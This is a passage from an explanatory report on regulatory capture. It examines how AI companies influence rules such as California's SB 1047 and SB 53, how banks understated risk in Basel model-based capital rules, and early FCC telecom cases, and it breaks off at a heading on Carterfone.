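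The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reports in *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* that 65 per cent of participants in meetings at OIRA represented regulated industry and 12 per cent represented public-interest groups. Rules discussed at a meeting were 29 per cent more likely to change. The meetings may not have caused the changes, since lobbyists ask for meetings about contested rules, which probably change more anyway. An investigator should compare the draft that went into review with the one that came out, and then check the changes against OIRA's public log of meetings, which gives names and dates but not the arguments.

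Litigation offers another chance to change the rule. Wagner and colleagues recount a case from Coglianese's research, an EPA rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups. Only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won several points during the rule-making but did not join the lawsuit, and the litigation undercut those gains. A trace that ended with the final rule would have counted those points as victories for the environmental groups. The settlement and any revised guidance are often available, but the negotiations that produced them are usually confidential.

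### Funded research and news coverage

Company information can also reach an agency through people who don't work for the company. Academic researchers often depend on AI companies for money and for the computing power they need to study large models. For each study the agency relied on, an investigator can look up its funding statement, its authors' other jobs and any gifts of computing time. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017) found that opponents of US tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not been peer reviewed.

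A funding statement doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies can support people who already sincerely agree with them. The agency will then hear more of that view than it otherwise would, even if every researcher is honest. One check is to compare funded and independent studies of the same question, but this fails where the company controls the only system anyone could study, because there will be no independent studies.

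News coverage is easy to search, but the findings depend heavily on how the researcher picks the articles. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from the periods around four events: the EU's final negotiations over the AI Act and the international AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. The researchers drew the other 25 at random from a set of articles they had collected because the articles concerned capture.

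Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The pooled figure, about 12 per cent, describes neither sample. Even the Reuters figure is weak evidence of how common lobbying was, because those articles covered summits, where ministers and executives make speeches. Such articles will contain many public arguments and few accounts of private meetings over technical definitions.

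The categories were also hard to apply. Two people labelled each article separately, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the 27 mechanisms, such as disregarding existing law, don't involve influence over a rule. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. Their list is useful as a set of places to look for capture, and the sample shows which arguments journalists were reporting. The most common argument, reported in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

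Press coverage may also affect whom officials regard as experts. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis that found that 67 per cent of quotations in the New York Times's AI coverage came from representatives of technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. To connect such coverage to a rule, an investigator would need to find an article in an agency's briefing papers, or an official who remembers acting on one.

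### Shared culture

Cultural influence leaves the fewest records. The legal scholar James Kwak (2013), writing about financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, traced it to group identity, status and social ties. Each can affect whose information an official believes, and none requires a company to supply information.

In AI policy, status seems to matter most. Experts raised it in seven of the interviews Wei and colleagues conducted. One said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another said that executives dismiss outside critics as old and out of touch. None of the experts suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance. That may be because there were few AI regulators in early 2024.

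Career histories, guest lists and advisory board memberships can show who had a chance to influence whom. The agency's documents sometimes offer stronger evidence of influence, for instance if they call company engineers "experts" and everyone else "stakeholders". But an official who went to university with an executive may agree with the company simply because its position seems right. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, some of whom had fought cybercrime as senior officials. They mixed useful expertise with points that suited their employer, and their standing made the two harder to separate.

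To test whether a company's status affects how its arguments are judged, an agency could have some staff assess technical submissions with the names removed and others assess the same submissions with the names showing. If the company's arguments did much better with its name attached, status would be a likely reason. Some of the difference might still be justified, because a company with a record of accurate reports deserves more trust than a stranger, so the agency would also need to check how accurate each party's past claims had been.

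## Testing whether a rule has been captured

Tracing drafts and meetings can show that a company changed a rule, but the change may have improved it. Carpenter and Moss argue that to establish capture, a critic should give an account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Ruling out other explanations is part of showing causation, but people who allege capture skip it so often that it should be a separate step.

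### Evidence that passes and fails

Investigators should define the public interest before they look at who won. For a drone rule, they might say that it should prevent more injury and damage than it costs to obey, which they can check with accident data. Defining the public interest as "whatever the manufacturers opposed" would fail, because no evidence could count against it. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether the standard should come from repeated democratic decisions or from welfare economics. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring an agency's rules against the purpose of the statute behind them, which courts already know how to do. This doesn't help when the statute itself may be captured.

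Showing that a policy changed requires a baseline. Good evidence would be, for example, a draft that required crash tests, a final rule that did not, and an independent estimate that more people would be hurt as a result. Finding that the final rule is inefficient is not enough, because agencies also make mistakes without industry influence. Listing who gained from the rule is not enough either. Stigler recommended inferring a law's true purpose from its effects, but the economist Roger Noll replied that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

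The best evidence of industry action is a dated request that came before the change, along with signs that officials relied on it. Motive alone is not enough. Carpenter and Moss also require proof that the industry knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, and they accept that some real cases will be missed as a result. Wei and colleagues' definition doesn't require this proof, so an investigator who finds influence and harm but can't prove knowledge can still call it capture, but should state that they are using the broader definition.

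Other explanations are where most allegations are weakest. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, points out that a correlation between policy and an industry's wishes may only mean that the two interests coincided. Three alternatives need checking:

- *Officials sincerely agreed with the industry.* Memos or speeches from before the first contact would support this. A sudden change of view after a series of private meetings would count against it.
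- *Elected leaders ordered the policy.* If an agency's approach changes with each new administration while the lobbying stays the same, politics is the better explanation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes White House officials pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI bills. Anyone blaming AI companies for the fate of those bills would have to account for that pressure.
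- *The industry was right.* Independent data that confirm the company's argument would support this, as would the same argument from people with nothing to gain.

A well-known case from 1927 shows how much these checks can matter. The Federal Radio Commission decided not to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers took this as a favour to existing stations. Wallach recounts in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that two historians went back to the record and found that engineers feared interference, manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs wanted to keep their frequencies. The broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

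Few cases pass every step. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples, as a case of an industry taking control of its regulator. Carpenter and Moss say the board comes closest to meeting their standard, but that even there, proof that the airlines' own actions caused the policy is "elusive".

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's recent bills on advanced AI make a good test case because their successive versions are public. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and a year later signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53.

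| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold; the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
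| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. So did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several Democratic members of Congress and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked for amendments in July 2024, including the removal of a proposed state agency and limits on lawsuits filed before any harm had occurred. The legislature made several of these changes, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

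Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by cost and size when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection supports wider coverage, yet SB 53 kept the computing threshold and added one for revenue. His stated reason for the veto therefore explains little about the law that followed. Newsom also asked Li and two others to lead a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party checks. SB 53 included the first three.

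The dropped audit requirement is the provision most worth testing for capture. Wiener's July 2025 draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but amendments in early September removed them. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, but OpenAI did not. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to certain federal or European commitments.

The experts' report is a reasonable statement of the public interest because it came out before the audits were dropped. It isn't neutral, since Newsom chose the group's leaders after vetoing SB 1047, and Li had opposed that bill and co-founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz. But given those ties, one would expect the report to be easy on industry, so its support for outside checks is more credible.

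The final bill was closer to the companies' position than the report and the July draft were, but further from it than existing law, because California had no such duties before SB 53. A critic has to choose one of these baselines and defend it. The July draft is the better baseline for judging the audit provision, and existing law is better for judging whether SB 53 as a whole was worth having.

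There is less evidence of causation. Technology companies had argued in earlier disputes that compulsory audits were too burdensome, which establishes a motive and a general position. The published versions of the bill show the deletion but not who asked for it. A company email proposing the cut before the amendment would supply much of the missing evidence. The deletion also has two other good explanations: Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto and needed Newsom's signature, and few organizations were qualified to audit such models.

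The record therefore supports the conclusion that industry opposition probably helped make the law milder, but not that the law was captured. If better evidence turned up on the audits, it would probably show weak capture of the corrosive kind. Strong capture would mean that SB 53 left Californians worse off than having no law, which is hard to believe given its publication and reporting duties. Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation by elected politicians is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can punish them.

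### The charge that AI companies want rules to shut out rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* had already made a similar complaint when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

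Sacks later made a stronger version of the argument that doesn't depend on bad faith. On a podcast in March 2026, Sacks allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological but still called the result capture, because large companies can carry the burden of regulation and new ones can't (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). In August Sacks added that an AI agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval. A queue does hurt small companies more. If approval takes nine months, a company with several products on sale can wait, but a start-up with eight months of cash will close. Carney avoids the word "capture" and calls the outcome "regulatory robbery".

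Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). SB 53 fits that description. Such exemptions address much of the worry about small start-ups, but they do less for a fast-growing company just below the threshold, which is the rival that matters most to a market leader. To test the charge, an investigator should identify the leader's closest competitors and work out whether the rule would cost them more than it costs the leader.

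Without bad faith, Sacks's version of the claim doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent. It could still meet the broader definition, but only with evidence that the public is worse off, and a barrier to entry isn't enough to show that. Kahn compares AI with restaurants, arguing that big chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules.

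### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why rules like these attract support from such different groups. In the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did better business when the legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law and helped ensure it was enforced, while the bootleggers could lobby quietly. Yandle claimed that such a coalition succeeds more often than either group would alone.

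The R Street Institute applies the idea to AI and casts safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison can explain why a bill passes, but the bill's merit depends on whether the Baptists are right about the harm. Suppose a compulsory safety test costs a large developer $20 million but brings it $50 million in extra profit by driving out smaller rivals. Its customers pay $100 million more because they have less choice. The public is $400 million better off if the test prevents $500 million in accidents, but $50 million worse off if it prevents only $50 million. The developer gains $30 million either way, so its gain is not evidence of whether the test helps or harms the public.

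The same problem arose outside AI when the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco. Wallach thinks it is easy to argue that the company wanted to keep out new competitors. Even so, the regulation might protect health. It is more useful to ask whether a different rule would have done as much good without the private gain. In Yandle's example, a special tax on Sunday alcohol sales might have cut drinking as much as the ban did, and raised money for the public instead of for bootleggers.

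It also helps to find out how the two groups are connected. A company may fund the advocates, borrow their language, or want the same law for its own reasons. Funding is the most worrying because it affects which advocates get heard, but it doesn't make their evidence wrong. *Reverse regulatory capture* recommends equal scepticism towards companies that lobby for regulation and those that lobby against it. By that standard, an investor who attacks safety rules as capture should face the same questions about money as a developer who supports them.

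### The charge that AI companies keep rules weak

The opposite accusation is that AI companies use their expertise to get weaker rules than the public needs. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this. The law professor Zephyr Teachout makes an unusually broad version of the accusation in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that AI companies warn of catastrophe and then ask for a regulator that handles only AI, a bar on state laws, and immunity from the antitrust laws against collusion. Each request, in her view, would shift oversight away from courts and state attorneys general and towards a new regime the companies could control more easily.

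AI companies' expertise gives them more influence over how they are regulated. The New Republic argued in June 2026 that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, even if their fears about AI are genuine, present themselves as the only people who understand their products well enough to say how to regulate them. In the same magazine, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) accepts the need for regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

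One reply to Teachout is that the companies do not act as a bloc. Amodei opposed the ban on state regulation in 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on both California bills. Another reply is that lawsuits mostly come after the damage, and a company that caused a large enough catastrophe could never pay for it. Teachout accepts that expert agencies can help, as long as states and private citizens can also enforce the law. The bar on state laws is therefore the most important of the three requests to test. It is hard to describe a new agency as an escape from existing law if it adds to that law. But if the agency replaced stricter state laws with a vague federal duty, that would be strong evidence that the rules had moved away from the public interest.

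Both accusations can be true of a single bill. A federal licence might keep out new developers while a clause overriding state law frees established ones from lawsuits. The test therefore works best on one provision at a time, including for the regulators proposed for the United States in 2026.

### When people disagree about the public interest

Wallach's main objection is that people usually disagree about what the public interest is. Calling an agency captured lets critics avoid explaining why its policy is bad, and a business that wins an argument fairly can look the same as one that has captured its regulator. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* similarly observes that scholars have not found an objective test for capture, because the usual definitions contain a value judgement.

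As the objection says, no test can settle what the public should want. But an investigator can run the test under several competing accounts of the public interest and report each result. Someone who cares most about preventing catastrophe will count the loss of SB 53's audits as harm, while someone who cares most about cheap and rapid development may count it as a benefit. The finding of harm is secure if a provision fails under every serious account. If it fails under only one, the finding should be conditional, for example "harmful if outside audits would have caught dangers that the companies missed". Evidence can then help to resolve part of the dispute, namely whether the audits would have caught those dangers.

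Misconduct can be easier to prove than harm, but each should be established separately. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, some officials at the US agency that regulated offshore drilling took bribes and lavish gifts from the industry. Yet a study that Wallach describes found broad public support for the agency's emphasis on energy production. The bribes were a reason to prosecute those officials whether or not the industry had captured drilling policy.

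Senator Sheldon Whitehouse proposed giving the job of testing rules for capture to inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, who have the investigative powers to trace industry influence. Carpenter liked the idea but worried that inspectors general were too busy, and was also wary of giving the job to universities, which increasingly depend on money from government and corporations.

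## Finance: bank capital rules built on the banks' own risk models

Bank capital rules are unusually useful for studying information capture, because banks report how risky their loans are and researchers can later count how many borrowers defaulted. Since 2007, many large banks have used their own risk estimates to calculate part of their capital requirements. The evidence is strong that banks skewed these estimates in their own favor, but much weaker that they had captured the supervisors who approved their models.

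### What capital is for and who estimates the risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and isn't borrowed from depositors or others. If a bank funds €100 million of loans with €8 million from shareholders, it can lose up to €8 million and still repay everyone else. Shareholders earn a higher return in good years if the bank uses less of their money, and deposit insurance and government rescues shift part of the losses in bad years to the public. Governments therefore set a minimum level of capital for banks.

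The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards for that minimum. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted assets into a few classes, each with a fixed "risk weight". An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 per cent, and a bank needed capital equal to 8 per cent of its weighted assets. A €10 million loan therefore required €800,000, however risky the borrower. Critics soon pointed out that this rewarded banks for picking the riskier borrowers in each class, because loans to them earned more interest but required no more capital (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*).

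The second accord, Basel II (2004), let banks choose between a standard approach and one based on their own risk estimates. Under the standard approach, most company loans kept a fixed weight unless a credit rating agency had rated the borrower. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimated each borrower's probability of default (PD) over the next year and put it into a formula. An advanced version also let the bank estimate how much it would lose in a default and how much the borrower would owe by then. Supervisors had to approve the models first. The Basel Committee wanted to keep total capital broadly level while giving banks an incentive to adopt the advanced approaches, so some reduction in required capital for using models was official policy.

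### One loan through the formula

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the calculation. Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a company with annual sales of at least €50 million. The loan has an effective maturity of 2.5 years, and the bank would lose 45 per cent of it in a default (the loss given default, or LGD). For a loan of this maturity, the required capital K, as a share of the loan, is:

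K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] / (1 − 1.5b)

N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how closely the borrower's finances follow the economy, and is approximately 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD). The maturity term b is (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)². The N term converts the average default probability into the probability for a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. The formula then subtracts the loss expected in an average year, which the bank should cover from income and provisions.

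| Step | Bank reports a PD of 1% | Bank reports a PD of 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link to the economy (R) | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default probability in a very bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year | 6.31% of the loan | 4.40% |
| Minus the expected loss | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Multiplied by the maturity factor | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Required capital | 7.39%, or €739,000 | 5.57%, or €557,000 |
| Equivalent risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |

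The risk weights match those in the Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). By halving the reported probability of default, the bank cuts its capital requirement by €182,000, about a quarter, on a loan whose real risk has not changed. Across €10 billion of similar loans, the reduction would be €182 million.

The proportional saving is larger for safer borrowers. Cutting a PD from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent lowers the risk weight from 29.65 to 19.65 per cent, a reduction of a third. The understatement is also very hard to detect. Among 1,000 of these borrowers, the honest estimate implies an average of one default a year, and the understated one implies one every two years. If defaults are independent and the honest estimate is right, there is a 74 per cent chance of no more than one default in a given year, which would give a supervisor little reason for concern.

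In the models of biased advice described earlier, a regulator discounts what an interested firm tells it. The Basel formula, however, uses an approved bank's estimate without adjusting for this bias. The Committee chose the one-in-a-thousand standard partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates, but that margin is the same whether a bank estimates its risk carefully or deliberately understates it.

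### Whether German banks shaded their estimates

Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 of the largest had adopted the model-based approach, and they moved their loan portfolios over in stages as supervisors approved each model. Two of these banks could therefore lend to the same company in the same year and both estimate its probability of default (PD), even though only one of them had a capital requirement that depended on that bank's estimate.

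The banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they affected capital requirements than where they did not, enough to cut the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent for a typical borrower. The lower estimates were also less accurate. In every year, loans under the model-based approach defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. The same banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, so the recession alone can't explain the error.

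The gap between reported PDs and actual default rates was widest among the loans the banks rated safest, where understating the PD lowers the capital requirement most. The average reported PD in this group was 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent of borrowers defaulted within a year. Banks with little capital also reported lower PDs than better-capitalized banks for the same company. Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the requirement on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

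The official discount for using models accounts for little of this. If the banks had applied the formula to their other loans, the average risk weight of those loans would have fallen from 61.6 to 59.0 per cent. The loans they did apply it to had an average weight of 49.0 per cent, although the two groups had almost the same recorded loss rates.

The banks may not have lowered any figure deliberately. PDs did not drop when existing loans moved to the new approach. The error was concentrated in loans made after the reform, possibly because staff had less reason to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower. Alternatively, each company may have borrowed from the bank whose model gave it the lowest PD, which would bias the reported PDs even if every bank was honest. But the interest rates suggest that the banks knew which loans were riskier, since they charged an average of 8.8 per cent on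 the model-based loans and 7.9 per cent on the others.

### Trading losses and shared loans

Large banks reported a trading "value at risk", an amount that losses should exceed on only one day in 100, which implies about 0.63 breaches per quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Breaches averaged 0.54 per quarter over the whole period, slightly below the expected rate, but the average was 0.09 before 2007 and 1.52 in the crisis years of 2007 to 2009.

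Volatile markets explain some of the jump, so the study compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity ratio fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. A bank that only took more risk would have reported a higher value at risk and would not have had more breaches.

The study also compared banks just above and just below a penalty threshold. A bank with five or more breaches in a year faced closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, so a bank with four had a strong reason to be careful, while one with five had already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Worse models may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity tended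 to choose less conservative ways of calculating the figure, which is a likely mechanism.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the probabilities of default (PDs) that US banks reported for the same borrower at the same time, using loans that several banks had made jointly. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. On average, the lowest estimate for each loan was 25 per cent below the middle one, and the highest was 69 per cent above it. A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported PDs 0.07 percentage points lower. This pattern was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less.

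Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates of default probability with each other rather than with actual defaults, so the low estimates might have been the accurate ones. But the estimates from weakly capitalized banks also explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks had left out information they had. The German study, which includes data on actual defaults, makes it even less likely that the low estimates were accurate.

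### The SEC's programme for investment banks

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks use a similar method. Firms that joined its voluntary programme could use mathematical models to calculate the capital of their brokerage businesses, and in return accepted SEC supervision of the whole group. Five firms came under the SEC's direct oversight: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. In March 2008 Bear Stearns ran out of cash and had to sell itself to JP Morgan with central bank support.

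The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that Bear Stearns collapsed despite meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. SEC staff knew that the firm was heavily in debt, that its mortgage holdings exceeded its own internal limits and that its mortgage risk managers lacked expertise, but they did not make it reduce those risks. About 13 people monitored the five firms in the programme. The SEC had approved four of them before finishing its inspections, and staff later let the firms' internal auditors do checks that the rule reserved for outside auditors.

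The programme set no limit on leverage, the ratio of a firm's debts or assets to its capital. The older rule had limited leverage to 15 to 1, but only for the brokerage subsidiaries, which could use a different test instead. The 2004 change therefore did not remove a cap on the investment banks as a whole.

The firms joined partly to get lower capital requirements, and they got them. But they also needed a supervisor for the whole group to avoid restrictions on their business in Europe, and no US agency had that role for them before 2004. The programme therefore weakened one rule but added oversight that had not existed. The SEC Office of Inspector General did not claim that the programme's failings had caused the collapse. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, responded that the main problems came from the agency's lack of legal authority over these groups (SEC, 2008). Cox ended the programme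 in September 2008, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work" (American Banker, *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*).

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York could less convincingly blame a shortage of staff or legal power, because it supervised some of the country's largest banks and kept teams inside them. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not acted on the dangers before the crisis. Beim's confidential report, which later became public, drew on interviews with New York Fed employees.

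Beim described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and did not press hard enough when they found a problem. Junior staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened or delayed findings. One employee told Beim's team of seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended encouraging dissent and hiring people who would speak up.

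This is better evidence of cultural capture than a list of dinners and former jobs, because it describes how supervisors behaved when they disagreed with a bank. But it relies on what employees recalled after a disaster, and it can't show how much safer bolder supervisors would have made the banks. Beim also found a widespread belief that markets would correct themselves and that banks could control their own risks. A supervisor who believed that would have deferred to the banks even without wanting to please them.

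### Captured, mistaken or competing for business

Behn and colleagues say their results are not evidence of regulatory capture, because a naive supervisor would have produced the same pattern. German supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, each with limited data, and they did not see the interest rates that showed the banks were understating risk. The large banks increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that stayed on the standard approach, but this gain alone is weak evidence of capture.

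Naivety explains the early underestimates better than the later ones. They continued until at least 2012, when supervisors already had several years of defaults to look at. But in 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit the use of models, and the European Central Bank began a review with more than 200 on-site examinations. Officials firmly on the banks' side would probably not have started either unless political pressure forced them to.

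Governments also had reasons to be lenient. A country that hosts a big bank gets jobs and tax revenue, while foreign creditors may bear part of the loss if it fails. In its 2011 report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland, Britain's Financial Services Authority described sustained political pressure to supervise with a "light touch" and protect London's competitive position. Such pressure is hard to distinguish from capture, because banks can encourage governments' fear that they will leave. One test is whether ministers raised the concern before the banks did.

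Banks controlled the information that determined their capital requirements, and the requirements ended up too low. This is information capture even if every supervisor was honest. It was weak capture, because the banks still had to hold about €46 billion against the German loans, which is far better than no rule. The evidence does not establish that banks also captured the officials, except perhaps in New York, where Beim's interviews suggest they did.

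### Rules that need less from the banks

The formula is still part of the international standards, as the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* shows, but regulators have added cruder rules. The simplest is the leverage ratio, which requires Tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' money) of at least 3 per cent of a bank's total exposures, whatever their risk. The risk-weighted rule requires Tier 1 capital of at least 6 per cent of weighted assets. For a €10 million loan with a reported PD of 0.05 per cent, that is €118,000, which the leverage ratio raises to €300,000. The leverage ratio adds nothing for a loan with a PD of 1 per cent, which already needs €554,000. Regulators apply both rules to the whole bank, not to single loans, so the leverage ratio has most effect on banks that hold many supposedly very safe assets, where the German study found the largest errors.

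A second repair is the output floor, which stops a bank's model-based total from falling below 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard approach. If every loan were like the one in the worked example, the floor would not affect an honest bank, whose average weight would be 92.3 per cent. A bank that halved its PDs would have to use 72.5 per cent instead of 69.6, but would still need over a fifth less capital than the honest bank. The floor therefore limits the gain from understating PDs but leaves much of the incentive in place.

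Supervisors can also run their own stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. The US Federal Reserve calculates these losses with its own models, using data from the banks, and the results help set each large bank's capital requirement. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors' models would solve the problem, because banks would shift towards assets whose risk those models underestimate. Keeping the models secret makes this harder, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and invite comments on them, which would help outsiders find mistakes but also help banks exploit them.

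| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leverage ratio in 2026 | 3% for large banks, plus a buffer for the largest, which regulators reduced from April 2026 | 3%, plus a buffer for the largest | 3.25% for major banks, not counting central bank reserves, plus buffers |
| Stress tests | The Federal Reserve's own models | Banks' projections, which supervisors challenge | Banks' projections combined with the Bank of England's analysis |
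| Floor under model results | 100% of the standard approach, under a 2010 law | 55% in 2026, due to reach 72.5% in 2030 | Due to start in January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030 |

At its 2026 level, the EU's floor would not raise the capital required even for the shaded loan in the example. The US floor is much stricter because Congress required large banks to meet the standard approach as well as the model-based one. In 2023 US regulators proposed to stop large banks from using their own models for credit risk, but the banks fought the package and the agencies did not adopt it in that form.

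The main objection to crude rules, which critics raised in the 1990s, is that a bank that needs the same capital for safe and risky assets will prefer the risky ones because they pay more. US regulators made a similar argument when they reduced the leverage buffer, saying the buffer discouraged the largest banks from low-risk business such as trading government bonds.

The incentive is real, but how much the objection matters depends on which other rules apply. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets and an average risk weight of 30 per cent. The risk-weighted rule requires €1.8 billion of Tier 1 capital and the leverage ratio requires €3 billion. The bank can replace safe loans with riskier ones without needing more capital until its average weight reaches 50 per cent, when the risk-weighted rule also requires €3 billion. If the bank estimates the weights honestly, it ends up riskier but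 still has the capital the risk-weighted rule requires. If it understates them, it can take on even more risk before that rule requires more capital, so a leverage ratio does not remove the need to check the bank's estimates.

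## Telecommunications: network facts that only the carriers held

A bank supervisor can eventually compare a bank's risk estimates with actual defaults. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and internet companies, has often had no similar way to check what companies tell it, because they own the networks and employ the engineers who understand them. For decades it relied on AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, to explain what would damage that system. More recently it has relied on internet providers to report which homes they can serve.

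### The Hush-A-Phone

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing the caller. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had gone into use. But AT&T's tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the FCC, forbade customers to attach anything the telephone company had not supplied. In December 1948 the maker complained to the FCC.

The D.C. Circuit described the evidence when it decided the dispute in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956). The telephone companies made only one claim of physical harm, that the clumsy device would lead people to leave their phones off the hook, and the FCC itself dismissed this as "largely conjectural". The remaining issue was sound quality. A caller who pressed the cup to the face for full privacy sounded quieter and somewhat distorted,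 which affected only the two people on the call. Even so, the FCC concluded in December 1955 that the device harmed the telephone system, and it let the ban stand.

The judges needed no engineering knowledge to reverse the FCC's decision. They searched the agency's findings for any harm to the wider system and found none. They also pointed out that AT&T accepted a customer's right to cup a hand around the mouthpiece, which was just as likely to muffle the voice.

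The FCC took seven years to decide, including more than four after the last oral argument. The delay itself helped AT&T, which could sell its own equipment unless the FCC stopped it, while its rival needed the FCC's permission.

Capture explains the 1955 decision better than a lack of technical capacity, because the FCC had the relevant facts and ruled for AT&T anyway. The economic historian Peter Temin writes that the FCC eagerly accepted AT&T's tenuous arguments about harm in the 1940s and 1950s. If this was capture, it was probably cultural, with officials sharing AT&T's belief that one company should control the whole system. But they may have come to that belief on their own, so the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement to show that the industry's deliberate action caused the policy.

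### Carterfone and the burden of proof

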